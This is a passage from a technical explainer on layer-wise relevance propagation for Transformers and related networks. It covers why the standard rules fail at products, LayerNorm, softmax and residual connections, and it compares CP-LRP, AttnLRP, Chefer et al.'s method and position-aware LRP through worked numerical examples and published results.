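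They trace this to the architecture. The network attaches the question to every pair of image locations before its dense layers, so the activations there already depend on which object the question is about. The z⁺-rule picks up that dependence without using any information from the layers that produce the answer, so the heatmap shows which parts of the image the network used but almost nothing about why it answered "metal" and not "rubber". *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets the maps from this whole family of methods as the input information the network used, not as a score for each input.

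### Batch normalisation and canonization

These rules all apply to layers, but the division of a network into layers is partly arbitrary. Batch normalisation is the standard example. During training, it rescales each neuron's total z using the mean and spread of that total over a batch of examples. After training, the mean μ and standard deviation σ are constants, and the layer computes s(z − μ)/σ + t, with a learned scale s and shift t. This step is linear, so a programmer can fold it into the linear layer before it by replacing that layer's weights w with sw/σ and its bias b with s(b − μ)/σ + t. The network's output stays the same for every input. Rewriting a network so that its layers fit the available rules is called canonization.

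Folding a batch normalisation into the linear layer before it can change the explanation without changing the output. Suppose a linear layer computes q = −2x₁ + 0.5x₂, and a batch normalisation with a scale of −1 turns it into −q. Together they compute 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, the total inside h₂. After folding, the z⁺-rule assigns all of h₂'s relevance to x₁, the only input with a positive contribution. Without folding, the relevance passes through the batch normalisation to q, and the z⁺-rule assigns all of it to x₂, the only input that contributes positively to q. LRP-0 assigns 2 times h₂'s relevance to x₁ and −1 times to x₂ in both cases.

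Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the standard requirements for attribution methods. It means that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. LRP-0 meets this requirement on ReLU networks because it equals gradient×input there, which depends only on the function the network computes. The z⁺-rule and LRP-γ violate it.

Folding batch normalisation removes one source of disagreement but leaves others. If we replace h₂ in the worked network with two identical copies whose output weights are 5 and −6, the output never changes, because the weights add up to the original −1. But the z⁺-rule now includes a positive contribution of 5 where there was none before, and the input relevances change from 1.67 and 3.33 to 3.18 and 1.82, which reverses their order.

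How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. If the goal is to learn how this particular network arrived at its score, one could argue that a network with two large opposing neurons does compute differently, and that the heatmap may reflect this. That argument is much weaker for batch normalisation, where the two versions differ only in how the same computation is written.

Folding may make little difference in practice. Arras and colleagues tried LRP with and without it on CLEVR-XAI and found no improvement, though their network had only four batch normalisation layers. Montavon and colleagues had skipped the normalisation layers of their image classifiers when propagating relevance backward. Folding is exact and takes little computation, but only because batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training.

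## Why do the standard rules fail inside a Transformer?

The four operations in a Transformer that cause trouble for the standard rules are LayerNorm, the product of two computed matrices, the residual addition and the softmax. LayerNorm computes its mean and standard deviation afresh for every input, so unlike batch normalisation, it has no constants to fold into a neighbouring layer.

Relevance reaches different tokens by different routes, some of which pass through more attention layers than others. An error in one of these operations can therefore change the tokens' relevance relative to each other as well as the overall scale, so multiplying all the final values by the same factor would not correct it.

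### Products count the relevance twice

If one term of the attention output AV has an attention weight a = 0.5 and a value v = 4, its output is o = 2. We'll assume its relevance is also 2. LRP-ε is defined for activations multiplied by fixed weights, so here we have to treat one factor as the activation and the other as the weight. Whichever factor we treat as the activation receives av/o = 2/2 of the relevance, which is 2. But both factors need a relevance, because the network computed both from the input. Applying the rule to each gives a total of 4, twice the output's relevance.

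*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proves that when two matrices are multiplied, the factors together receive exactly twice the relevance of the product. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the proof also covers the z⁺-rule. Gradient×input double-counts too, since for o = av, a·∂o/∂a and v·∂o/∂v both equal av. Attention contains two such products, QKᵀ and AV. If the softmax between them passed relevance on unchanged, V, Q and K would each receive the full amount and the total would triple.

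Halving each share restores the total, but it's hard to justify making the halves equal. A product, unlike a sum, has no separate term for each input, and setting either factor to zero removes the whole output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives the example 2·3·4 = 24. If LRP splits the relevance equally at each multiplication, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 when a program computes (2·3)·4, but 12, 6 and 6 when it computes 2·(3·4). This violates implementation invariance, as the z⁺-rule did with batch normalisation. It can also happen in real Transformers that leave out the softmax, where a programmer can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV).

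### Normalisation makes the relevance disappear

The divisor in LayerNorm is √(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the vector's entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero (it has nothing to do with LRP's stabiliser). The obvious way to get a rule is to linearise the operation at the actual input, which amounts to gradient×input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the total relevance then shrinks to

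Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ε/(Var + ε) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

With Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about one millionth of the relevance passes back through layer normalisation to its inputs. The rest goes to the constant term of the linearisation, which acts like a bias. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99 per cent, but for these values it is 99.9999 per cent.

Rescaling the input to LayerNorm barely changes its output. For example, LayerNorm turns both (3, −1, −2) and (6, −2, −4) into about (1.39, −0.46, −0.93). The sum of all the gradient×input terms measures how fast the output changes when every input grows by the same percentage. For LayerNorm that rate is practically zero, so the terms must almost cancel.

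The individual terms need not be zero, but they aren't much use. For the first output, 1.39, they are 0.033, 0.055 and −0.088. The input 3, which produced most of this output, gets 0.033, less than the 0.055 given to the −1 beside it. In BERT, a widely used text model, a normalisation follows every attention and feed-forward block, so relevance is lost repeatedly on the way back to the input.

### Residual additions can produce huge opposite relevances

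Addition is linear, so LRP-0 applies to a residual connection unchanged and conserves relevance. But when the two branches nearly cancel, LRP-0 can assign them very large relevances of opposite sign. Chefer and colleagues consider two branches with the values eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, whose sum is always 1. With a = 10, the values are about 22,026 and −22,025. If the sum has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives each branch a relevance equal to its value.

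As with the neuron whose contributions were 10 and −9.99, these large shares do no harm as long as the relevance of the sum stays in proportion to its value. Whether it does depends on the rules in every layer above. If one of them assigns too much relevance to a sum near zero, dividing by that sum magnifies the excess.

Chefer and colleagues ran into numerical instabilities at residual connections. They attribute these instabilities to the activation functions in Transformers, which can return negative numbers. Two branches that both end in ReLU can't cancel when they are added, because ReLU never returns a negative number.

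### Softmax returns something for nothing

The softmax of four zeros is 0.25 in each position, and in general N zeros give N outputs of 1/N. The scores don't raise these outputs, which are the softmax's default values and act much like a bias. A rule that conserves relevance must still assign the outputs' relevance to the scores, even though the scores are all zero. It could pass each output's relevance to the score in the same position (the identity rule), or linearise the softmax and spread the constant term evenly over the scores.

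The damage appears at the next step, when LRP propagates relevance back through QKᵀ. Suppose a score of 0 is the sum of 6 and −6, and the softmax rule gives it a relevance of 0.25. LRP-ε divides each term by the score plus a stabiliser. With a stabiliser of 10⁻⁶, it assigns a relevance of 1.5 million to the 6 and −1.5 million to the −6. If the score had received no relevance, both terms would have received none.

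Achtibat and colleagues compared four ways of explaining one digit that the language model LLaMA 2-7b had predicted correctly. The model had been given a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high a 1922 expedition had climbed. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, two later repairs to LRP, the relevances lay between about −4 and 4. The other two runs kept AttnLRP's rules everywhere except at the softmax, where one used the identity rule and the other spread the constant evenly. In those runs the relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

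In theory these enormous numbers still cancel, but they can't in bfloat16, the number format Achtibat and colleagues used for their experiments. It keeps only two or three significant digits, so the rounding error on a relevance of 10¹⁵ is in the trillions. This is a single prompt, but a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude leaves little doubt that these combinations of rules fail.

Letting the constant term absorb its share avoids the explosion, but the linearisation may still describe the softmax badly. If two scores are both 10, each output is 0.5. Linearising the first output assigns 2.5 to its own score and −2.5 to the other, and leaves the whole 0.5 to the constant term. This implies that lowering the first score to zero would reduce the output by 2.5, although the output is only 0.5. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* names this mismatch as a likely source of error,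 because attention may look flat even though removing one token would change it completely.

The errors combine when gradient×input passes through a whole attention layer. Ali and colleagues work out the change in total relevance for a head, which is one of several attention computations that a layer runs side by side. If the scores and the token vectors both average zero under the attention weights, the total changes by

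2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ · ∂f/∂yⱼ

Here Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between the attention scores q for output token j and the token vectors x, and ∂f/∂yⱼ is the gradient at that output. The covariance is rarely zero because the scores depend on the tokens. The change can have either sign, so the explanation may give some heads too much weight and others too little.

### Attempts on translation models

Ding, Liu and colleagues made the first attempt at LRP for attention in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (2017), published the same year the Transformer appeared. They studied an older kind of network, a recurrent one with an attention layer, which translated Chinese into English. For matrix multiplication they used the basic rule without a stabiliser, and they ignored nonlinear functions. They don't mention the softmax, and Achtibat and colleagues assume that they used the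 identity rule for it.

For products of individual numbers, Ding and colleagues divided the relevance in proportion to the factors, so the share for u is u/(u + u′). With factors of 0.5 and 4 and a relevance of 2, the shares are 0.22 and 1.78. They add up to the right total, but the split depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, since factors of 1 and 2 have the same product but their shares would be 0.67 and 1.33. If the factors have opposite signs, the denominator can approach zero, which makes the shares very large. For factors of 0.5 and −0.4, the rule assigns 5 and −4 times the relevance.

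The heatmaps could still be informative. In one faulty translation, the network left out the Chinese word for "house" (the parliamentary chamber). The attention weights pointed to the right word and so did not reveal the problem, but the relevances showed that the end-of-sentence marker had more influence. However, Ding and colleagues presented only a handful of such cases and did not measure whether the relevances were accurate.

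In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied these rules to a translation Transformer to find which of the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, mattered most. This use of LRP tolerates more error because relevance only had to reach the heads, not the input. They also rescaled the relevances within each layer, which removed any inflation common to all its heads.

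LRP ranked a few heads in each layer far above the rest. Many of these attended to neighbouring words or to syntactic relations such as verb and object, and one in the first layer attended to rare words. As a check that didn't use the relevances, Voita and colleagues trained switches that could turn heads off. The heads with recognisable roles were turned off last. With ten heads left, the English–Russian model stayed within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. This supports the ranking of heads, but it doesn't test the relevances for any particular sentence.

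A second project had to follow relevance all the way down. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each new word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words already translated. For the softmax, LayerNorm and residual connections they defined the contribution of input i to output j as

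zᵢⱼ = fⱼ(0)/n + xᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ

where n is the number of inputs and fⱼ(0) is the output when all of them are zero. They then divided relevance among the positive contributions only, as in the z⁺-rule. They had also tried including the negative ones, but the heatmaps showed no reasonable pattern.

The formula makes LayerNorm conserve relevance, but it can distribute that relevance strangely. For the vector (3, −1, −2), the contributions to the first output are again 0.033, 0.055 and −0.088. Dropping the negative contribution gives 37.5 per cent of the relevance to the 3 and 62.5 per cent to the −1. At the softmax, the term fⱼ(0)/n spreads relevance evenly over scores of zero, as in the LLaMA experiment.

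Researchers disagree about how badly the whole method fails. Voita and colleagues write that the contributions of all tokens add up to the prediction. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the method does not conserve relevance inside attention. The proof about matrix products supports them, unless the total was rescaled at some point. They also left the method out of their comparison because of numerical instability, but for this they rely on preliminary experiments by Achtibat and colleagues, and two researchers belong to both groups.

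The published LLaMA example is inconclusive because it combined the softmax rule with LRP-ε in the layers below. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions, so it never divides 6 by the sum of 6 and −6, and the relevance scores would not have exploded at that step.

The doubling is more worrying for Voita and colleagues' measurement, which compares the relevance of the source sentence with that of the translation so far. Relevance reaches the two through different sets of attention layers, so the extra relevance from each product could shift the balance between them. Comparisons under similar conditions are probably safer than the absolute shares. For example, the source's share fell sharply when the model had to continue a random, unrelated sentence, as one would expect.

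### Normalised relevance combined with gradients

Chefer and colleagues tackled the doubling and the large opposite relevances with one correction. Wherever two computed tensors (arrays of numbers) u and v meet, in an addition or a matrix product, they first calculate the relevances Rᵘ and Rᵛ in the ordinary way. They then rescale them:

R̄ᵘ = Rᵘ · |ΣRᵘ| / (|ΣRᵘ| + |ΣRᵛ|) · ΣR / ΣRᵘ

Here ΣR is the total relevance arriving from above, and the formula for v is the same with u and v swapped. The formulas rescale each tensor's relevance so that its total is proportional to the absolute value of its original total. For the product of 0.5 and 4, the relevances of 2 and 2 become 1 and 1, so they no longer add up to twice the relevance that arrived.

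The correction for residual connections is less convincing because it can assign positive relevance to a branch that lowered the sum. If the branches contribute 101 and −100 and the sum has a relevance of 1, the rescaled relevances are 0.502 and 0.498. Bach and colleagues pointed out the same flaw in dividing relevance in proportion to absolute size.

The formula also limits only the total relevance of each tensor, not the relevance of its individual entries. Suppose u is (22,026, −22,025), v is (−22,025, 22,026), and each entry of their sum, (1, 1), has a relevance of 1. The relevances within each tensor already total 1, so the rescaling leaves the huge individual relevances unchanged.

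These relevances are only an intermediate step. At every attention map, the method multiplies each weight's relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It averages over the heads and keeps only positive values. It then adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all the layers:

Ā = I + (mean over heads of ∇A ⊙ R)⁺

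C = Ā⁽¹⁾ · Ā⁽²⁾ · … · Ā⁽ᴮ⁾

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and B is the number of layers. The final heatmap is the row of C for the classification token, a special token from which the model computes its answer. Attention rollout multiplies the plain attention maps, and this method is essentially rollout with weights that depend on the class.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a Vision Transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They masked 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels, starting with the most relevant in one test and the least relevant in another, and averaged the model's accuracy over that range. They also measured how well the heatmaps matched hand-drawn outlines of objects. All the numbers are percentages, and the masking results are for the predicted class.

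| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels matching the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 |
| Last attention map | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 |
| LRP stopped at the last attention map | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 |

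Plain LRP scores nearly the same in both masking tests, about as a random ordering of the pixels would. It does far better when it stops at the attention map nearest the output, so most of the error must arise between that map and the input.

Plain LRP was at a disadvantage in this comparison, however, because the version used sets negative activations and weights to zero. This suits ReLU networks but discards much of what a Transformer computes. This version also produced nearly the same maps for different classes, as expected from a rule that follows only positive contributions.

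The new method does distinguish classes, and it had the best scores in all three tests. But its output is no longer relevance in LRP's sense. The relevance of an attention weight is already roughly the weight times its gradient, and the method multiplies by the gradient again. Achtibat and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of mean squared relevance. The values don't add up to the score being explained, and since the method keeps only positive ones, it can't show evidence against a class.

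It's also unclear how much propagating relevance through the lower layers contributes. The full method matched 79.70 per cent of the pixels, while using only the attention map nearest the output, still weighted by relevance and gradient, matched 78.32 per cent. In a follow-up, Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP and kept the attention maps and their gradients.

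## Which propagation rules have been designed for Transformers?

Chefer and colleagues kept the standard rules and rescaled the relevance afterwards. Two other methods change the rules. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance passes through attention only via the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also sends relevance back through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

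The two methods handle normalisation the same way. They differ in how they divide relevance between two factors that both depend on the input, a problem researchers had already met in recurrent networks.

### Product rules for LSTMs

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one word to the next. It controls this memory with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the input. It multiplies a signal by a gate to set how much of the signal gets through.

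Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four ways to divide the relevance of such a product. For a gate of 0.5, a signal of −0.4 and a relevance of 1, the rules give these shares:

| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 1 |
| In proportion to the factors | 5 | −4 |
| In proportion to their absolute size | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 |

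*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) traces the first rule to a 2017 paper by Arras and others, the second to Ding and colleagues, and the equal split to a 2018 paper by Arjona-Medina and others.

Intuitively, the first rule makes sense because a gate controls the flow of information but isn't information itself. Arras and colleagues also derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition, which needs a reference point where the product of gate and signal is zero. A sigmoid gate is never zero, so the signal must be zero at that point. At the nearest such point, the gate's value is unchanged, so the gate gets no relevance. The derivation is exact if the signal comes from a linear function or a ReLU, but only approximate for the usual tanh.

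Four rules were tested on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes. Up to five words were removed from each of 1,849 sentences, starting with the most relevant word if the network had classified the sentence correctly. The signal-takes-all rule did as well as occlusion, while the other three did little better than removing words at random. The signal-takes-all rule also passed a test with a known answer, in which small LSTMs added two numbers from a longer sequence. The relevance it gave each of the two numbers correlated almost perfectly with the number's value.

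### CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant

In attention, the weights play the part of the gate and the values play the part of the signal. CP-LRP treats the attention map as if it were the fixed weight matrix of a linear layer and applies LRP-0. For one entry of the value vectors,

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢvᵢ / Σₖ Aⱼₖvₖ) · R(oⱼ)

where Aⱼᵢ is the weight that output token j puts on token i, and oⱼ is the output. This is the LSTM rule in another setting, as both Ali and colleagues and the 2025 comparison by Arras and colleagues point out. The deep Taylor argument carries over too, because a softmax never returns exactly zero except at positions that the model masks out.

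Holding the attention weights constant removes several of the earlier failures. Relevance is not counted twice, because the values are the only factor that receives it when the weights and values are multiplied. No relevance reaches the softmax or the product QKᵀ, so queries and keys get none. A token can still receive some through its value vector and the residual connection.

For LayerNorm, CP-LRP holds the divisor constant. The remaining step, subtracting the mean, is linear, so LRP-0 applies again. For the vector (3, −1, −2) from the previous section, subtracting a third of each entry from the first entry leaves contributions of 2, 1/3 and 2/3, which total 3. The first output therefore passes 67 per cent of its relevance to the 3, 11 per cent to the −1 and 22 per cent to the −2. Plain gradient×input assigned more relevance to the −1 than to the 3.

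Residual additions keep the ordinary rule, which is less dangerous than before because the rules above them no longer introduce excess relevance.

Ali and colleagues implement their rules by treating the chosen quantities as constants and then computing gradient×input. According to the 2025 comparison, the first implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding which components of a language model carry out a task, still includes the attention rule among its rules for Transformers.

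### AttnLRP, operation by operation

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP leaves part of the computation unexplained. They use deep Taylor decomposition to look for a rule for every operation, and they apply LRP-ε to ordinary linear layers in language models.

An element-wise function, such as the activation function in a feed-forward layer, has one input and one output, so the identity rule gives all the relevance to that input. This rule has the same effect as replacing the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, the substitution that Ancona and colleagues found in LRP-ε. The ratio stays finite near zero for common Transformer activations such as GELU and SiLU, because they return zero when their input is zero.

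The identity rule also applies to dividing by the standard deviation in a normalisation layer, while LRP-ε handles the subtraction of the mean. The result is the same as in CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues say they derive what had been a heuristic, by expanding the normalisation around a reference point of zero, where the entries of the vector no longer affect one another.

That derivation is weaker than it looks. With LayerNorm's small constant at 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1,000, but the actual ratio of output to input is about 1 for a vector with a variance of 1. The constant term of the expansion has to make up the difference, and returning this term to the only remaining input gives the identity rule whatever the slope was. The better argument for the rule is that it conserves relevance and divides it sensibly, as with the vector above.

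For a product of N numbers, AttnLRP gives each factor 1/N of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule in two ways. The first uses a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which assigns the whole product to each factor. Subtracting the excess evenly leaves equal shares. The second uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result. If absent factors count as zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, so that factor is credited with the whole product. Each factor comes last equally often, so the averages are equal.

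The equal split depends on that baseline of zero. Suppose the weight is 0.8, the value is 1, and the baseline for the weight is 0.5, as it would be if attention were even over two tokens. The Shapley calculation then gives 0.15 to the weight and 0.65 to the value. CP-LRP uses the actual weight as the baseline, so the value receives all the relevance. Both rules have derivations, but neither derivation shows that its baseline is the right one.

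Matrix multiplication combines the last two steps. Each entry of AV is a sum of products, so AttnLRP first divides its relevance among the products with LRP-ε and then halves each share:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢvᵢₚ / (2oⱼₚ + ε) · R(oⱼₚ)

Here p indexes the entries of the value vector. The formula for vᵢₚ is the same except that it sums over the output tokens j. The same rule applies to QKᵀ, with half of each score's relevance going to the query and half to the key.

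Between the two products lies the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues linearise it at the actual scores and let the constant term absorb its share. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ the resulting attention weight and R′ᵢ the relevance of that weight, the score gets

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

The bracketed term compares the relevance of weight i with the share it would get if the total relevance were divided in proportion to the attention weights. This term comes from the derivative of the softmax, in which raising one score increases that score's weight and reduces all the others.

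The constant term accounts for the softmax's default output, which does not depend on the scores. The factor xᵢ also prevents the explosion at QKᵀ described earlier, because a score of zero now has zero relevance. When a score is close to zero, dividing by it only cancels the factor xᵢ.

The same instability might explain why the equal split performed so badly in LSTMs. A sigmoid returns 0.5 for an input of zero, so a gate can receive substantial relevance even when the sum fed into its sigmoid is close to zero. Passing this relevance through the sigmoid unchanged and then dividing by that sum would again produce large shares of opposite sign. The signal-takes-all rule avoids this by assigning no relevance to the gate.

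### One attention output under both methods

Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two tokens whose values are 1 and 6. The output is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2. CP-LRP assigns a relevance of 0.8 to the first value and 1.2 to the second.

AttnLRP halves these shares, so the values get 0.4 and 0.6, and so do the weights. The weights came from the scores 1.386 and 0, and their ratio is 4 to 1 because e^1.386 ≈ 4 and e^0 = 1. The relevance of the weights adds up to 1, so the softmax rule gives the first score 1.386·(0.4 − 0.8) ≈ −0.55 and the second score 0·(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.

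| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of token 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Score of token 1 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Score of token 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant term of the softmax | none | 1.55 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

The number is negative because the first score lowered the output by directing attention to the smaller value. If both scores had been zero, the head would have averaged 1 and 6 and returned 3.5. CP-LRP can't show this effect because it explains how the head used its attention weights but not how the scores determined them.

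The second score's relevance of zero is less meaningful. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the softmax, which depends only on their difference. But adding 1 makes the scores 2.386 and 1, and their relevances become −0.95 and 0.40. Subtracting 0.693 instead makes the scores 0.693 and −0.693, and each gets a relevance of −0.28. The total is always −0.55, but the split depends on an offset that doesn't affect the network's output.

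This arbitrariness does not always affect the relevance of the tokens. Suppose the extra 1 comes from a constant that the network adds to both scores. LRP-0 then divides the first score's −0.95 into −0.55 for the original 1.386 and −0.40 for the constant. The second score's 0.40 goes entirely to the constant. The original terms have the same relevance as before, and the constant's two shares cancel. The offset therefore matters much less for the relevance of the input than for the relevance of individual scores.

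### What each choice gains and loses

The main gain from AttnLRP is that it assigns relevance to queries and keys. When an attention head uses a word in a question to look up a fact in a passage, the fact arrives through the values, but the question word acts through the query, and CP-LRP gives the word no relevance for that role. This gap is largest in models with a separate encoder and decoder, where some attention layers take their queries from one sequence and their values from another. Under CP-LRP, the sequence that supplies the queries to such a layer can receive relevance only through the residual connection.

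Researchers can also use relevance inside the network to choose which neurons to investigate. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, a prompt about where ice bears live, and it answered "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sugary treats of the candy store". The example shows how relevance inside the network can be used, but it doesn't show that AttnLRP's attention rules are needed, because these neurons are in feed-forward layers, where CP-LRP also assigns relevance.

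Researchers have also used AttnLRP to change a model's behaviour as it runs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images or sound. For each word the model generates, the method adjusts the keys and values to move relevance from text tokens to image or sound tokens, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original predictions. This raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Relevance is evidently a useful signal here, but the result is a weaker test of the rules for queries and keys, because changing the keys also changes the attention weights, and with them the relevance of the values.

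AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance. In the worked example, the values and scores receive a total of 0.45 out of an initial 2, and the constant term absorbs the rest, whereas CP-LRP passes the full 2 to the values. Achtibat and colleagues count the relevance absorbed by the constant term as conserved, as Bach and colleagues did with biases. In their 2025 comparison, Arras and colleagues state that the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance, though they accept the analogy with a bias as a justification.

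The lost relevance is a particular concern when attention is sharp. If the two scores are 10 and 0, the first token gets almost all the attention and the output is about 1. The softmax is almost flat there, so AttnLRP gives the scores a relevance of about −0.001, even though they are the reason the output is about 1 rather than 3.5. The values still receive only half of the output's relevance, and the constant term absorbs the other half. A head that attends almost entirely to one token therefore passes on half as much relevance as it would under CP-LRP, while the residual connection around it passes on its full share.

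Achtibat and colleagues say this flattening could stop relevance altogether when the softmax is at the output of a classifier, and suggest raising the temperature to make the softmax less sharp. They consider the flattening harmless within attention because relevance can still flow through the values. It does not make the calculation unstable there, but the halving still occurs.

The equal split also makes AttnLRP's results depend on how a programmer groups a product, as with 2·3·4 in the previous section. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* measures this effect on a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax. With the same weights, the two possible groupings of the matrix product gave AttnLRP heatmaps with a correlation of only 0.79.

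The signal-takes-all rule doesn't have this problem as long as it's clear which factor is the signal. If the 4 is the signal in 2·3·4, it gets the full 24 under either grouping. As an alternative, the same paper suggests treating a whole attention block as one operation with its own rule, much as canonization merges batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer, but it leaves developing that rule to future work.

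Neither method is clearly preferable on these grounds, and each has outperformed the other on some benchmarks. Explaining how a model computed its attention weights requires AttnLRP or a similar method. CP-LRP is simpler and conserves total relevance, but it treats those weights as given.

### Vision models need another setting

Achtibat and colleagues found that LRP-ε produced sparse heatmaps without visible noise in language models, but noisy ones in Vision Transformers, as it does in deep image classifiers. They suspect that text models are less affected because words are discrete, but they don't test this.

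Their remedy for vision models is to use LRP-γ, with a modified formula, in the convolutional layer and the linear feed-forward layers. The formula for ReLU networks gives extra weight to positive contributions, because an active ReLU neuron always has a positive total. A neuron in a Transformer can have a negative total that still matters. If its contributions are 2 and −3, the total is −1, and the ReLU formula with γ = 1 changes the contributions to 4 and −3. The shares are 4 and −3 times the neuron's relevance, so the contribution that opposed the neuron's output gets the positive share. The modified formula gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the total. It changes 2 and −3 to 2 and −6, so the shares are −0.5 and 1.5 times the neuron's relevance.

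The value of γ has to be tuned to the model and the dataset, which Achtibat and colleagues call crucial for accurate results. This setting seems to matter more than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. On the standard Vision Transformer they tested, switching CP-LRP from LRP-ε to LRP-γ more than doubled its faithfulness score, and AttnLRP with LRP-γ scored only 2 per cent higher than that.

They also suggest a version of the softmax rule for vision models that follows only positive contributions, but it takes more computation. Where efficiency matters, they recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does. *Playing the Network Backward* supports that advice with results from a different method that also holds attention weights constant. On a Vision Transformer, letting full gradients through the attention blocks reduced the method's score for locating the object from 0.711 to 0.624.

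### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself treats tokens as an unordered set, so Transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that all earlier LRP methods for Transformers dropped the relevance belonging to this positional encoding. Their method, position-aware LRP (PA-LRP), adds rules to keep it.

In the simplest design, the model adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. The position vector may be learned or computed from a fixed formula using sines and cosines. PA-LRP uses LRP-ε to divide the relevance of the sum between the two vectors. If the token contributes 3 and the position 1 to an entry with a relevance of 4, the token gets 3 and the position gets 1. Reporting only the token's share would omit a quarter of the relevance. Bakish and colleagues found that positions received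 between 9 and 22 per cent of the total relevance in three sizes of DeiT, a Vision Transformer.

But a user can easily avoid losing this relevance without a new rule, by stopping at the sum and assigning its whole relevance, 4, to the token at that position. Dividing the relevance helps show whether a word mattered for its meaning or for its place in the sentence.

Many language models, including the LLaMA family, use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key in every attention layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. AttnLRP treats the rotation as a fixed weight matrix, so the query or key gets all the relevance. The total relevance is conserved, but the complaint is that position gets none of it. PA-LRP applies the equal split for products, which gives the rotation half the relevance of each rotated query and key. It stores the rotation's share separately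 for every layer and adds it to the token's relevance at the end, counting only positive entries.

Bakish and colleagues support the change with a toy model whose output depends only on position. Standard LRP gives every token in this model zero relevance, which they consider unfaithful. That result could also be considered correct, since changing the words would not change the output. The judgment depends on whether position is treated as an input, like a word, or as part of the model, like a weight.

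They also give a rule for ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts each attention score according to the distance i − j between two tokens. The rule gives position i the available relevance multiplied by i/(i − j). Tokens 1,000 and 998 are the same distance apart as tokens 3 and 1, but the multiplier is 500 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second. The result therefore depends heavily on where the counting starts. Their experiments didn't test this rule, because they used models with rotary or learned encodings.

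PA-LRP usually did better than AttnLRP in perturbation tests, which remove or add parts of the input in order of relevance. On film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, PA-LRP scored 0.796 on one measure and AttnLRP scored 0.779 (higher is better). In tests on three DeiT models, masking the least relevant image patches first left accuracy about 4 points higher on average with PA-LRP than with AttnLRP. In tests masking the most relevant patches first, PA-LRP did worse in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

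Position probably did not produce these gains. Positional relevance alone scored 0.771 on LLaMA 2-7B, nearly as good as AttnLRP, and Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign of how much information positions carry. With rotary encoding, however, their rule defines a position's relevance as half the relevance of the query and key at that position. The "position only" heatmap is therefore largely a sum of query and key relevance over all the layers, and it would highlight important words even if their order hardly mattered.

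PA-LRP's results also depend heavily on how it adds up the layers. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate stores for each layer, the score fell from 0.796 to 0.759, and this version did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures they report for LLaMA 2-7B on these reviews. Keeping positional relevance was therefore not enough to improve the explanations.

### State-space models

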